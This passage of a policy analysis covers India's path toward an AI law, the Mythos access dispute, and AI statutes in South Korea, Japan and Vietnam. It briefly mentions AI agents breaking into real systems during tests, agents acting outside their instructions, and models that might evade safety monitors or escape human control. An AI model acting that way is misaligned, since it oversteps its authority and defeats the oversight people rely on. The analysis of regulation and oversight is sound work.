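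At the New Delhi AI summit in February, Vaishnaw called for a new legal framework for cybersecurity, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026). On 11 June he told the Press Trust of India, in an interview quoted by IAPP, that the country needed a new AI law because the world of AI was so different from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 9 July he said that MeitY would start consulting and drafting.

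Vaishnaw's October statements were therefore less sudden than they looked. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month, but said that "just having a law" would not be enough to regulate AI. On 23 October he went further, saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" and now required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He now promised the paper in the "coming weeks".

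Officials used the words "law", "regulation" and "rules" loosely throughout these months. MeitY can make rules under the IT Act by itself, but it would probably need Parliament to pass a law before it could impose duties on a foreign developer that is not an intermediary. Krishnan said in July that the ministry could prepare draft legislation but that he could not comment on when it would come out.

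### The delayed consultation paper

Vaishnaw has described the paper only in broad terms. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that it is meant to cover safety and security, limits on harm, training for workers, inclusion and a "human-first approach". Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also lists psychological risks. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw called "safety related to AI use" the most important point and spent some time on deepfakes.

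Training and inclusion are odd subjects for a regulatory paper because they depend mostly on public spending, and a law can do little about them by imposing duties on companies. According to EconoTimes, Vaishnaw named banking, insurance, manufacturing and other sectors that were adopting AI quickly in his speech on 23 October, but he proposed no duties for any of them.

The paper was due by 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had delayed it, citing developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper also linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. MeitY's explanation could mean that officials are adding provisions on frontier models that they had not meant to include, or that they are waiting for the technology to stabilise before they propose anything. Waiting would be a mistake, since frontier models have shown no sign of stabilising.

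### Why the government changed its mind

Vaishnaw did not say on 23 October what had prompted the change. He had earlier noted, correctly, that the IT Act is old, but it was just as out of date in December 2025, when the government was content with it.

Krishnan came closer to giving a reason in July, when he said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now "regulating access to certain frontier models", according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He saw this as a sign of how far opinion had moved. The US shift may also have made a law easier to defend in India, where officials had long worried about falling behind less regulated competitors. Other explanations are inferred from events at the time.

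Cyberattacks using AI are the most likely main cause of the move towards a law. Vaishnaw's February remarks were about cybersecurity, and Krishnan made his 3 July statement at an industry event on the same subject, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation*. In early June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against frontier AI. IBM later classed 26 per cent of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated and put the average cost of a breach at a record 255 million rupees, nearly 16 per cent more than a year earlier. The 26 per cent figure warrants some caution because IBM sells security products and it is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. IAPP reported the figures in August, too late to have influenced the June and July statements.

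However, fear of cyberattacks does not by itself require an AI law. Hacking is already a crime in India, and regulators can make companies protect their systems whatever tools the attacker uses. For example, the power ministry told Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the Central Electricity Authority was finalising rules to keep control of grid equipment, including solar inverters, within the country (*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, 2026).

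Concern about deepfakes explains the paper's expected contents better than it explains why the government changed its mind. The government had already regulated deepfakes, and Krishnan said in July that existing law had been adequate for the initial concerns about them. MeitY was also proposing to tighten the February rules, without a new Act, by requiring labels to stay visible throughout a video. There was still pressure to do more. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes about a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why victims had to go to court over clearly abusive material.

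By October, developers had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real systems during tests, which may also have influenced Vaishnaw. The last possible influence is the difficulty India had in getting access to the strongest models for cybersecurity.

### Access to Mythos

Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A bank can use such a model to find and repair weaknesses, but a criminal can use it to break in. India worried that attackers would use a model like Mythos against Indian systems, and that Indian defenders would not have it.

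Anthropic restricted access to Mythos from the start. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a small number of Indian organisations received a preview version through Project Glasswing, a programme that had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities worldwide. The organisations' names are not public, so it is unclear whether any were banks. Indian financial technology companies also sought controlled access, according to Kawale and Panda's *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (2026).

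The RBI treated Mythos mainly as a threat. On 5 June, its deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed that the RBI had issued advisories and said it was fully equipped to deal with the danger, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. He expressed this confidence more than three weeks before the banks' own assessments were due.

On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the American export order, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). A month later, India was negotiating for access with both the company and the US authorities. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, had set up a "war room" to look for vulnerabilities with other models, which offered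 about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. It is unclear what that percentage measures. If the other models find two-thirds of the flaws that Mythos would, an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could still exploit the rest.

After a delay, CERT-In got partial access to Mythos, for controlled tests with limited data in an isolated environment. An official expected the agency to widen the tests gradually if they proved useful, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

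The export order is unlikely to have prompted the change, because Vaishnaw had called for an AI law the day before Anthropic suspended access. The order may have strengthened the case for a law afterwards, and Krishnan mentioned American limits on access in July. But an Indian statute cannot make Washington grant an export licence. The natural responses to losing access are negotiation and domestic alternatives, and India has pursued both. In November the government was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That would protect these sectors from another sudden suspension, but might leave them with weaker models.

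The threat from models like Mythos explains India's move towards an AI law better than the loss of access to them does. The RBI was already worried about that threat before the suspension, and a law could at least do something about it.

### "Techno-legal" rules in a statute

The consultation paper is meant to be the foundation of a techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). In the December 2025 answer, Prasada said the term meant combining legal safeguards with technological solutions, such as government-funded tools for detecting deepfakes and protecting privacy. The government can fund research without a statute, so a techno-legal law would have to do more than that.

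Parliament could set a duty and let MeitY specify the technology. For example, the Act could require a company that sells a bill-paying AI agent to keep the agent within the limits each customer sets. MeitY's rules could then specify a spending cap built into the software, a log that nobody can alter and an automatic stop if the agent tries to exceed the cap. An inspector could test all of these, and the ministry could update the requirements without going back to Parliament.

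This would work well for labels, logs and permissions, but much less well for the abilities of a frontier model. An inspector can confirm that a spending cap works, but no current test can prove that a model will never help a hacker who phrases the request cleverly enough. A techno-legal statute might therefore regulate the easily checked things in great detail and neglect more dangerous ones.

The approach would also give MeitY a lot of discretion, and the ministry has recently stretched its existing powers. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June, MeitY gave it three days to explain why it should not face action under the safe harbour provisions, and asked it to hold back the feature in India until the ministry had finished consulting. MeitY reasonably feared that criminals would use the feature for impersonation, but IAPP notes that the episode raised the question of whether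 the safe harbour had become a way to approve products before launch. MeitY had tried to introduce pre-launch approval for AI models in March 2024. A new Act could limit this practice by listing the grounds for holding back a product and allowing appeals, or it could make the practice legal without such limits.

### The industry's responsibility

Vaishnaw said on 8 October that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry". IANS paraphrased him as giving companies the "primary responsibility" for tackling AI's risks. He could have meant self-regulation, or that the law should require companies to do the work and pay for it while a regulator checked the results.

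Self-regulation and a statutory duty would differ greatly in practice. If a developer's coding agent turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, self-regulation would let the developer decide how much testing was enough and whether to tell anyone what it found. Under a statutory duty, the developer might have to test the agent to an agreed standard, report serious findings to CERT-In and pay a penalty if it concealed them. The developer would do most of the work in both cases because it knows the system best, but only the statutory duty would give the government a reason to believe the results.

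The government also plans a control that needs no new Act. Vaishnaw said that it would approve a list of start-ups and other companies, and that only those on the list could bid for AI projects in central and state departments. The aim is to make sure that departments use AI safely. This could be quite effective, because companies that want government contracts have a strong reason to meet the conditions for approval. But it would not affect companies that sell only to private customers, and its value for safety depends on conditions that Vaishnaw has not described.

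### Proposals from lawmakers and experts

In March 2026 the parliamentary committee hoped that the Digital India Act, the long-promised replacement for the IT Act, would soon pass. The home ministry had told the committee that the Act was in preparation and would provide a new central legal framework for the "emerging issues of AI". The ministry's statement is hard to reconcile with Prasada's answer of December 2025, and suggests that the two ministries had different views of what India needed.

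The committee called for safeguards in proportion to each system's risk and for "stringent monitoring", but it did not say what the AI provisions should contain. Mostly it asked ministries to keep it informed. It also urged MeitY to speed up its draft rules on deepfakes, although the final rules had taken effect more than a month earlier. Parliament will need to follow the subject more closely if it is to improve a government bill.

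Individual members made more specific proposals, though about children rather than AI. Baijayant Panda's bill would require a parent's permission before a child under 13 could open a social media or gaming account. Kartikeya Sharma's would restrict young people's access to social media at night. Manish Tewari's bill is the most relevant to AI, because it would make platforms anticipate risks to children and design their services to reduce them. A similar duty could require a chatbot company to test how its product responds to a distressed 14-year-old before release. IAPP expected none of the three bills to reach debate.

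A new law could also settle, with little downside, whether chatbots qualify for safe harbour, the question Tewari put to the government in July. If an Act explicitly made companies responsible for what their own chatbots write, victims would know whom to sue, and MeitY would no longer have to stretch rules meant for social networks to cover chatbots.

The Business Standard opinion column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) describes frontier AI as a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and urges India to strengthen evaluation and oversight. IAPP columnist Shivangi Nadkarni wants the law to connect the government's promotion of AI with unanswered questions about responsibility, safety and redress.

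The industry's position is less clear. Vaishnaw said in June that discussions with companies were under way. Companies may well accept a law that mainly clarifies duties they already expect, since many financial firms have told the RBI they wanted clearer rules.

### Harmful uses or frontier developers

An Indian AI law could focus on people and organisations that use AI in India, or also impose duties on the developers of frontier models. The table gives examples of what each approach might require.

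| Problem | Law on harmful uses | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack on a bank | Punish the attacker; make the bank repair known flaws | Test the model's hacking ability and tell CERT-In the results |
| A fake video of a candidate | Penalise the maker; make platforms remove it | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| A chatbot that worsens a user's distress | Make the app's operator check ages and refer users to help | Test the model on such conversations before release |
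| An agent that acts outside its instructions | Make the business using it keep a way to shut it down | Show that the developer can contain the model and shut it down |

Most official statements support the first approach. Vaishnaw's most important point was safety in the use of AI, and his main example was deepfakes. The sectors he named on 23 October are users of AI. Krishnan spoke in July of guardrails that "AI platforms must follow", a phrase that might include developers but could equally mean social networks and chatbot apps.

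There are a few signs of interest in the second. Vaishnaw said on 23 October that human oversight should extend across AI systems as well as their use. He also urged the countries with the leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, which suggests he sees evaluation as partly an international task. IANS wrote in July that policymakers were working on a framework for the risks of frontier models, but did not attribute this to Krishnan or any other official. MeitY's explanation for the December delay is the best evidence that the drafters now care about frontier models, although it does not show that they plan to regulate those models' developers.

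A law limited to harmful uses would still be worth having because it could settle the chatbot question and give victims of biased or carelessly built systems a clearer way to seek compensation. But it would do little about the danger that probably worried the government most in June, because the attacker may be abroad and the developer would have no legal duties to India.

Duties on developers would be harder to design than they appear in the table. Conditions on commercial sales in India, the obvious way to reach a foreign company, might never have applied to Mythos, because Anthropic offered it to only a few Indian organisations and for a time the American government restricted even that. A criminal elsewhere with access to a similar model could still have attacked an Indian bank. Strict conditions could also have made it harder for India to get access to Mythos, which it was requesting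 from Anthropic as it started to draft its rules.

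## AI laws in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

While India was still deciding whether it needed an AI law, three other Asian countries passed one. Japan's parliament approved its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after it was enacted, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence followed on 1 March. All three laws promote AI as well as govern it, but they place very different demands on companies. Japan's law calls on companies to cooperate with the government. Vietnam's and South Korea's laws regulate AI systems according to the risk of their use, and South Korea's also places safety duties on the developers of the largest models.

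### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Act covers generative AI, frontier models and "high-impact" systems, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes a separate set of duties for each.

High-impact systems operate in ten sectors, such as health care and energy, where a mistake can endanger people or their basic rights. A company must decide for itself whether its product is high-impact. If it is, the company needs a plan for protecting users, a way for a person to supervise the system and intervene, and records of its safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before putting the AI into a product. That wording is weak because a company accused of skipping the assessment can argue that it made an effort to do one.

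The transparency rules are firmer. A company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a deepfake needs a label people can clearly recognise, so hidden metadata is not enough. A company may omit some or all of these notices if the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name, or if it uses the AI only internally.

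Of the Act's duties, those on frontier models matter most for misuse and loss of control. They apply to "high-performance" AI, which the science ministry defines as AI trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A draft safety notice required developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, manage incidents, and report to the ministry by set deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a high-performance model used in a high-impact sector is subject to the duties for both high-performance and high-impact AI.

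Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the safety duties a world first. The claim holds only for individual countries, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists the draft decree's thresholds as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea over three months. These thresholds would easily cover the big American developers but might miss a small foreign laboratory with a dangerous model.

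South Korea's science minister can send inspectors and order a company to correct or suspend a service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, and the Act has no criminal penalties. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that a company is fined only if it ignores a corrective order. Shin & Kim's more detailed account says that a company can be fined directly for failing to notify users in advance, while a missing label leads to an order.

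The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, and officials said they might extend it. The absence of fines in 2026 therefore doesn't show that companies are complying. In the first months of the year, the ministry worked on explaining the law, with a final decree, guidelines and a help desk for companies unsure whether the Act covers them.

CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, had objected to the draft decree's transparency duties, impact assessments and process for deciding which systems are high-impact. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) welcomed the Act's support for data and AI adoption, but said its definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary tools. It also said the Act made companies report on their procedures when the government should be checking how well their systems perform.

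IAPP raised the more basic problem that the Act itself gives little detail about who owes which duty. If a recruitment firm in Seoul builds its software on an American model and the software rejects older applicants, the firm and the model's developer could each expect the other to have checked for bias.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act and the Hiroshima AI Process

In early 2024, Japan's government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law Japan passed a year later mostly promotes AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it "innovation-first".

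Most of the Act's 28 articles set out the government's duties. They direct it to fund research, share computing facilities, train specialists and write a national AI plan. They also set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member.

Companies' main duty under Japan's AI law is in Article 7, under which businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025, official English text). Under the same article, they should also try to use AI actively, so avoiding it out of caution would go against the article's aim. The government has said it expects the Act to apply to foreign companies, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

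Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an enforcement power. It requires the government to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice. If a foreign chatbot helped schoolchildren make fake nude pictures of their classmates, officials could study what happened and advise the developer to block such requests. If the developer refused, the Act would give officials no power to seize documents, suspend the service or impose a fine. They would have to look for an offence under another law.

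The cooperation Japan's government asks of companies depends partly on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started in May 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. In October that year, the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers who follow the code test models before and after release, publish their capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and protect the models from theft. The risks it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. In 2025, the OECD began publishing developers' own accounts of how they follow the code.

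The Hiroshima code covers dangerous capabilities far more directly than Japan's Act does. The Act is linked to the code through Article 13, which requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 17, which requires it to take an active part in making those norms. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government measures, so a company that ignored guidelines based on the code would arguably be breaking a statutory duty, though it would face no consequences.

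Under this arrangement, Japan does not have to invent its own tests, and a developer that already reports to the OECD has little extra to do. But the G7 code is voluntary and developers describe their own conduct, so Japan's guidelines rely on whatever information developers choose to disclose.

The cabinet has since approved the first national AI plan, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The Act's effects are otherwise hard to assess because it creates no orders, fines or filings to count. It requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and to act on the results if necessary, so Japan could add stronger powers later.

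### Vietnam's risk classes

Vietnam's AI law takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out three risk classes for AI systems. High-risk systems can significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or national interests. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. The law does not apply to AI used only for defence, security or encryption.

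Vietnam's law also bans certain acts whatever the system's risk class, such as using fake people or events for systematic deception that causes serious harm, or exploiting children and old people. Another ban covers false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. In a one-party state, officials could easily apply that ban to political criticism.

Another provision, relevant to loss of control, bars anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms by which humans oversee an AI system. This would cover a company that switched off a safety monitor to save money, but it does not require anyone to show that the monitor would work against a model that tried to evade it.

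Providers classify their own systems. A provider is whoever offers the system under its own name, even if another company built it. Before launching a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must prepare a file explaining the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national website. The website issues an identification code automatically, so no official has to approve the notification.

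The rules are stricter for high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the system so that a person can intervene. Before release, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that these requirements have been met. An independent body assesses some systems, and providers may assess the others themselves. This resembles the pre-release approval that MeitY demanded in March 2024, but Vietnam's requirement is set by statute and applies to a published list of systems.

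Providers and users of AI must report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours and other serious ones within five working days. The law's definition of a serious incident includes events that only risk causing significant harm, so it would cover a near miss on a power grid. The ministry can order a company to suspend or recall a system.

Vietnam's compensation rule is unusually strict. A hospital in Hanoi must compensate a patient injured by its high-risk diagnostic system even if the hospital followed every requirement. It can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer, subject to its contract with them. The patient therefore knows whom to sue, which India's proposed graded liability would not guarantee. But a small clinic whose contract limits recovery could end up paying for a foreign developer's mistake.

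### Incentives and delays in Vietnam

About a third of Vietnam's law concerns money, infrastructure and training. Start-ups and smaller companies can get free template documents, vouchers for computing power and help with the cost of conformity assessments. A national fund will invest in AI companies and research, and its rules allow for some projects to fail. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports that the ministry plans to set up the fund in 2026–2027. Companies can also test products in a regulatory sandbox. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that Vietnamese generative AI systems that meet the conditions would have legal protection during testing.

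Some provisions favour domestic control more than innovation. The prime minister can list important AI applications in essential sectors. Listed applications must run on national infrastructure, so a foreign developer that serves its model only from data centres abroad could lose that business.

Vietnam's government had not finished most of the practical rules when its AI law took effect in March. The first detailed rules, Decree 142, came into force on 1 May. A company launching a new chatbot that spring had to notify the ministry. But on 5 June the notification website had still not opened, and the ministry had announced no other formal way to file, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

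Vietnam then listed its high-risk AI systems in Decision 33, dated 30 June. MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts 46 of them. Thirty-one are in transport, seven concern ethnicity and religion, seven are in education, health care and banking combined, and one is in litigation. The emphasis on transport makes sense for physical safety, but the list includes surprisingly few systems in lending and medicine, where India's RBI and health authorities see some of the greatest risks to individuals.

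According to Tilleke & Gibbins, many of the listed systems count as high-risk only if their output is the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review. This encourages companies to keep a person involved, but it also gives them a way to avoid the strictest duties, because a clerk who approves 300 automated decisions a day can look like human review on paper.

Most AI systems on Vietnam's high-risk list must comply by 1 March 2027. Those operating in health care, education and finance before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027. Officials can suspend a system before its deadline if they find a risk of serious harm, according to the transition rules in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

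### Releasing one frontier model in all three countries

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $20 billion releases a chatbot in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam. The chatbot can also make realistic images. The developer trained the underlying model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and more than a million South Koreans use it every day. The table assumes that the model meets all of South Korea's criteria for high-performance AI.

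| | South Korea | Japan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the government | Results of its safety work; a local representative | Nothing | A risk classification, before launch |
| Test | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | No legal duty; the Hiroshima code asks for testing | No test of dangerous capabilities |
| Tell users | That they are using AI, and which images AI made | No specific duty | That they are dealing with AI; images need machine-readable marks |
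| Incidents | Manage them and report to the ministry | No legal duty to report | Report serious ones within 72 hours or five working days |
| Largest fine under the AI law | 30 million won (about $20,300) | None | No figure in the law |
| Other consequences | An order to correct or suspend the service | Guidance and advice | Suspension, recall, damages, possible prosecution |

In Vietnam, the developer would determine the chatbot's risk level itself, and the level would probably be medium because of the chatbot's images. If a Vietnamese bank then used the model to make loan decisions, the bank's system might be high-risk and need a conformity assessment. But that assessment, like the validation the RBI expects of Indian banks, would cover lending and not dangerous capabilities.

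Vietnam's rules have another gap. Decree 142 classifies AI systems, and applies to a model only when it is part of a system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. If the American developer published the model's weights without offering a chatbot, it might have nothing to classify. A Vietnamese start-up that built a product on those weights would have to complete the classification paperwork, though it would know much less about the model than the developer.

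Of the three countries, only South Korea would therefore legally require the developer to tell the government about the model's most serious risks. South Korean inspectors could also order the developer to fix a problem. Japan would have to rely on the developer's voluntary reports, and Vietnam would mostly learn about dangerous behaviour after an incident.

South Korea's maximum fine is far smaller than the EU's. For most breaches by a general-purpose model developer, the EU can fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, almost 30,000 times South Korea's maximum.

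Vietnam's draft law proposed a much tougher penalty, with fines of up to 2 per cent of the previous year's revenue for serious violations, according to VietNamNet. A company with $20 billion in revenue could have been fined up to $400 million. The final law removed the 2 per cent figure and left the government to set administrative penalties.

In November Vietnam's government issued Decree 401, which sets fines of up to 200 million dong (about $7,500) for organisations in the digital technology industry, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The decree takes effect on 22 December, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). It probably does not cover breaches of the AI law, because that law removed the AI chapter from the digital technology statute. If the government set a similar maximum fine for AI breaches,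 it would be even lower than South Korea's.

The developer of a foreign chatbot could face a much larger fine for breaking Vietnam's data protection rules than for misclassifying the chatbot. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* describes fines of up to 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue, or up to 3 billion dong, for breaking the rules on assessing transfers of personal data abroad. A foreign chatbot may well make such transfers by sending its users' conversations to servers in another country.

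### What South Korea's compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is a legal line drawn at the number of calculations used to train a model. Engineers estimate that number for a language model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under South Korea's threshold. Training one with 450 billion parameters on the same data would take about 1.08 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold, although the two models would probably have very similar abilities. Both would be far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

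This measure appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. Because it is a number, companies also have less room to dispute it than the term "unreliable" in MeitY's 2024 advisory. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities without a separate rule.

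The 10²⁶ threshold looks much harder to justify. South Korea took the figure from an American national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily. In September 2025 the government thought no model in the world had reached it, but expected some to do so soon. In December 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. South Korea's special safety duties would not apply to those models, however good they were at finding software flaws or answering questions about pathogens.

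The ministry's other criteria cannot fill this gap. DLA Piper describes high-performance AI as AI that passes the compute threshold, uses cutting-edge technology and poses a significant risk to users' safety and rights. A model has to meet all three conditions, so a model below the threshold is not covered even if it poses a significant risk, and a model above it is excluded if it does not. The rules on labels and high-impact uses would still apply to the smaller model, but they do not address weapons or loss of control.

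Better training methods make the problem worse every year. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, developers could match a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model use more computing power on each question after its release. A count of training operations reflects little or none of the ability gained in these ways. Specialised biology models can also be much smaller than a general chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen.

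Officials also could not reliably determine on their own which models exceed the compute threshold. Anthropic wrote that public estimates of its training compute had usually been too high. South Korea would need to ask developers for the figure and have a way to check it.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would be a sensible start because it would cover far more current models, and developers that sell in Europe already have to monitor that level. But any fixed number will become outdated, and a lower one covers more harmless models. The EU partly avoids this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. South Korea could do the same, using results from tests of hacking or biological knowledge. Since the number is in the decree, not the Act, the government could change it fairly quickly.

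This also weakens the case for an Indian rule with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exempt local start-ups but also many of the foreign models the rule was meant to cover.

### Statutes with weak penalties

A $20,300 fine will not deter a frontier developer. The power to suspend a service is the strongest reason to think South Korea's Act does something a voluntary code could not. Losing a million daily users for a week would cost a company far more than the fine and would be widely reported. However, a company could ignore an order and pay the fine, and a suspension is hard to enforce against a foreign service with no staff in the country, which may be one reason the Act requires local representatives.

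A statute can also change behaviour before anyone enforces it. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters to assess compliance before launching a product, and large companies have lawyers to act on such advice. A bank or hospital that buys AI may require compliance in its contracts. Companies also cannot opt out of a law when it becomes inconvenient, as they can with a voluntary code.

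These advantages depend on having a definite duty. A company's lawyer can tell whether it has labelled an image, but not whether it has "cooperated with the government's measures", as Japan's Act requires. The Act's direct effect therefore differs little from that of a code the government endorses. It goes further than Nasscom's playbook by giving officials a mandate to investigate harm, making a cabinet-level body responsible, and requiring a review of the law, but these provisions all apply to the government and have very little effect on developers.

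The best defence of Japan's approach is that companies there may follow non-binding official guidance because they deal with the same ministries for decades and value the relationship. This is plausible for a Japanese manufacturer but less so for a foreign developer whose most important regulators are in California and Brussels, particularly if following the guidance meant delaying a release while competitors went ahead.

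South Korea's combination of clear duties and small fines may work well enough for everyday harms, and there will be some evidence once the grace period ends. It looks too weak for frontier models. A developer with a serious safety problem might save hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing on time, so the law needs a penalty of roughly that size, or a credible power to stop the release, to change the developer's decision.

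### Whether a developing country can afford a binding law

Vietnam, a developing country much poorer than Japan or South Korea, legislated on AI twice in 2025. The National Assembly first passed a digital technology law with provisions on AI, then replaced those provisions with a separate AI law later that year. Vietnam's example counts against the argument that a developing country cannot bear the cost of an AI law, which is part of the case for delaying one in India.

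Vietnam kept compliance costs down in several ways. Most companies classify their own products, the high-risk list covers only 46 kinds of system, and Decree 142 exempts many office tools and internal systems. A provider can reuse technical documents written to equivalent international standards, and a data protection assessment can replace part or all of the risk file. The state promises to help smaller companies pay for conformity assessments. These measures would be just as practical in India, and they weaken the claim that binding rules must be too burdensome for small firms.

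There is little evidence yet of how much the law burdens companies. Most companies with existing systems have until March 2027 or later to comply, so even a very expensive law would have done little damage by now. Vietnam Briefing reports that registered foreign investment rose by 74 per cent to $54.85 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The law has clearly not deterred investors from the country as a whole, but that total covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about AI.

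Vietnam's experience does support a narrower version of the cost argument. Writing the law was evidently much easier than building the institutions to run it, since the website was missing and the high-risk list was late. Inspectors who can read a system's logs and judge a risk assessment are scarce everywhere, and India's regulators would face the same shortage across a much larger economy. Passing a law early at least gave the Vietnamese government deadlines for solving these problems, but it left companies with duties they could not reliably fulfil in the meantime.

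Vietnam's law is affordable partly because it doesn't require anyone in the country to do the hardest work, which is testing whether frontier models could help with weapons or try to escape human control. Those tests would take specialists and computing power that the ministry would struggle to pay for. The law also doesn't require foreign developers to hand over their own test results, although this would cost the state much less than running tests itself. Inspectors can, however, ask for technical files, logs and training data when they examine a company.

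## Proposed AI laws in Canada, Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom

South Korea, Japan and Vietnam each passed an AI law. Canada, Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom set out to impose binding duties on AI developers, but none had passed a broad AI law by the end of 2025.

| Country | Proposal | How far it got | What applied in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025, before a committee had reached it | A voluntary code for generative AI |
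| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | The Senate passed it in December 2024; the lower house ended 2025 without a vote | Data protection law and electoral rules on deepfakes |
| Australia | Ten mandatory guardrails, September 2024 | Left out of the National AI Plan of December 2025 | Existing laws and voluntary guidance |
| United Kingdom | Duties on the most powerful models, promised in July 2024 | The business secretary rejected an AI law on 6 December 2026 | Voluntary testing, with a cybersecurity bill before Parliament |

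### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

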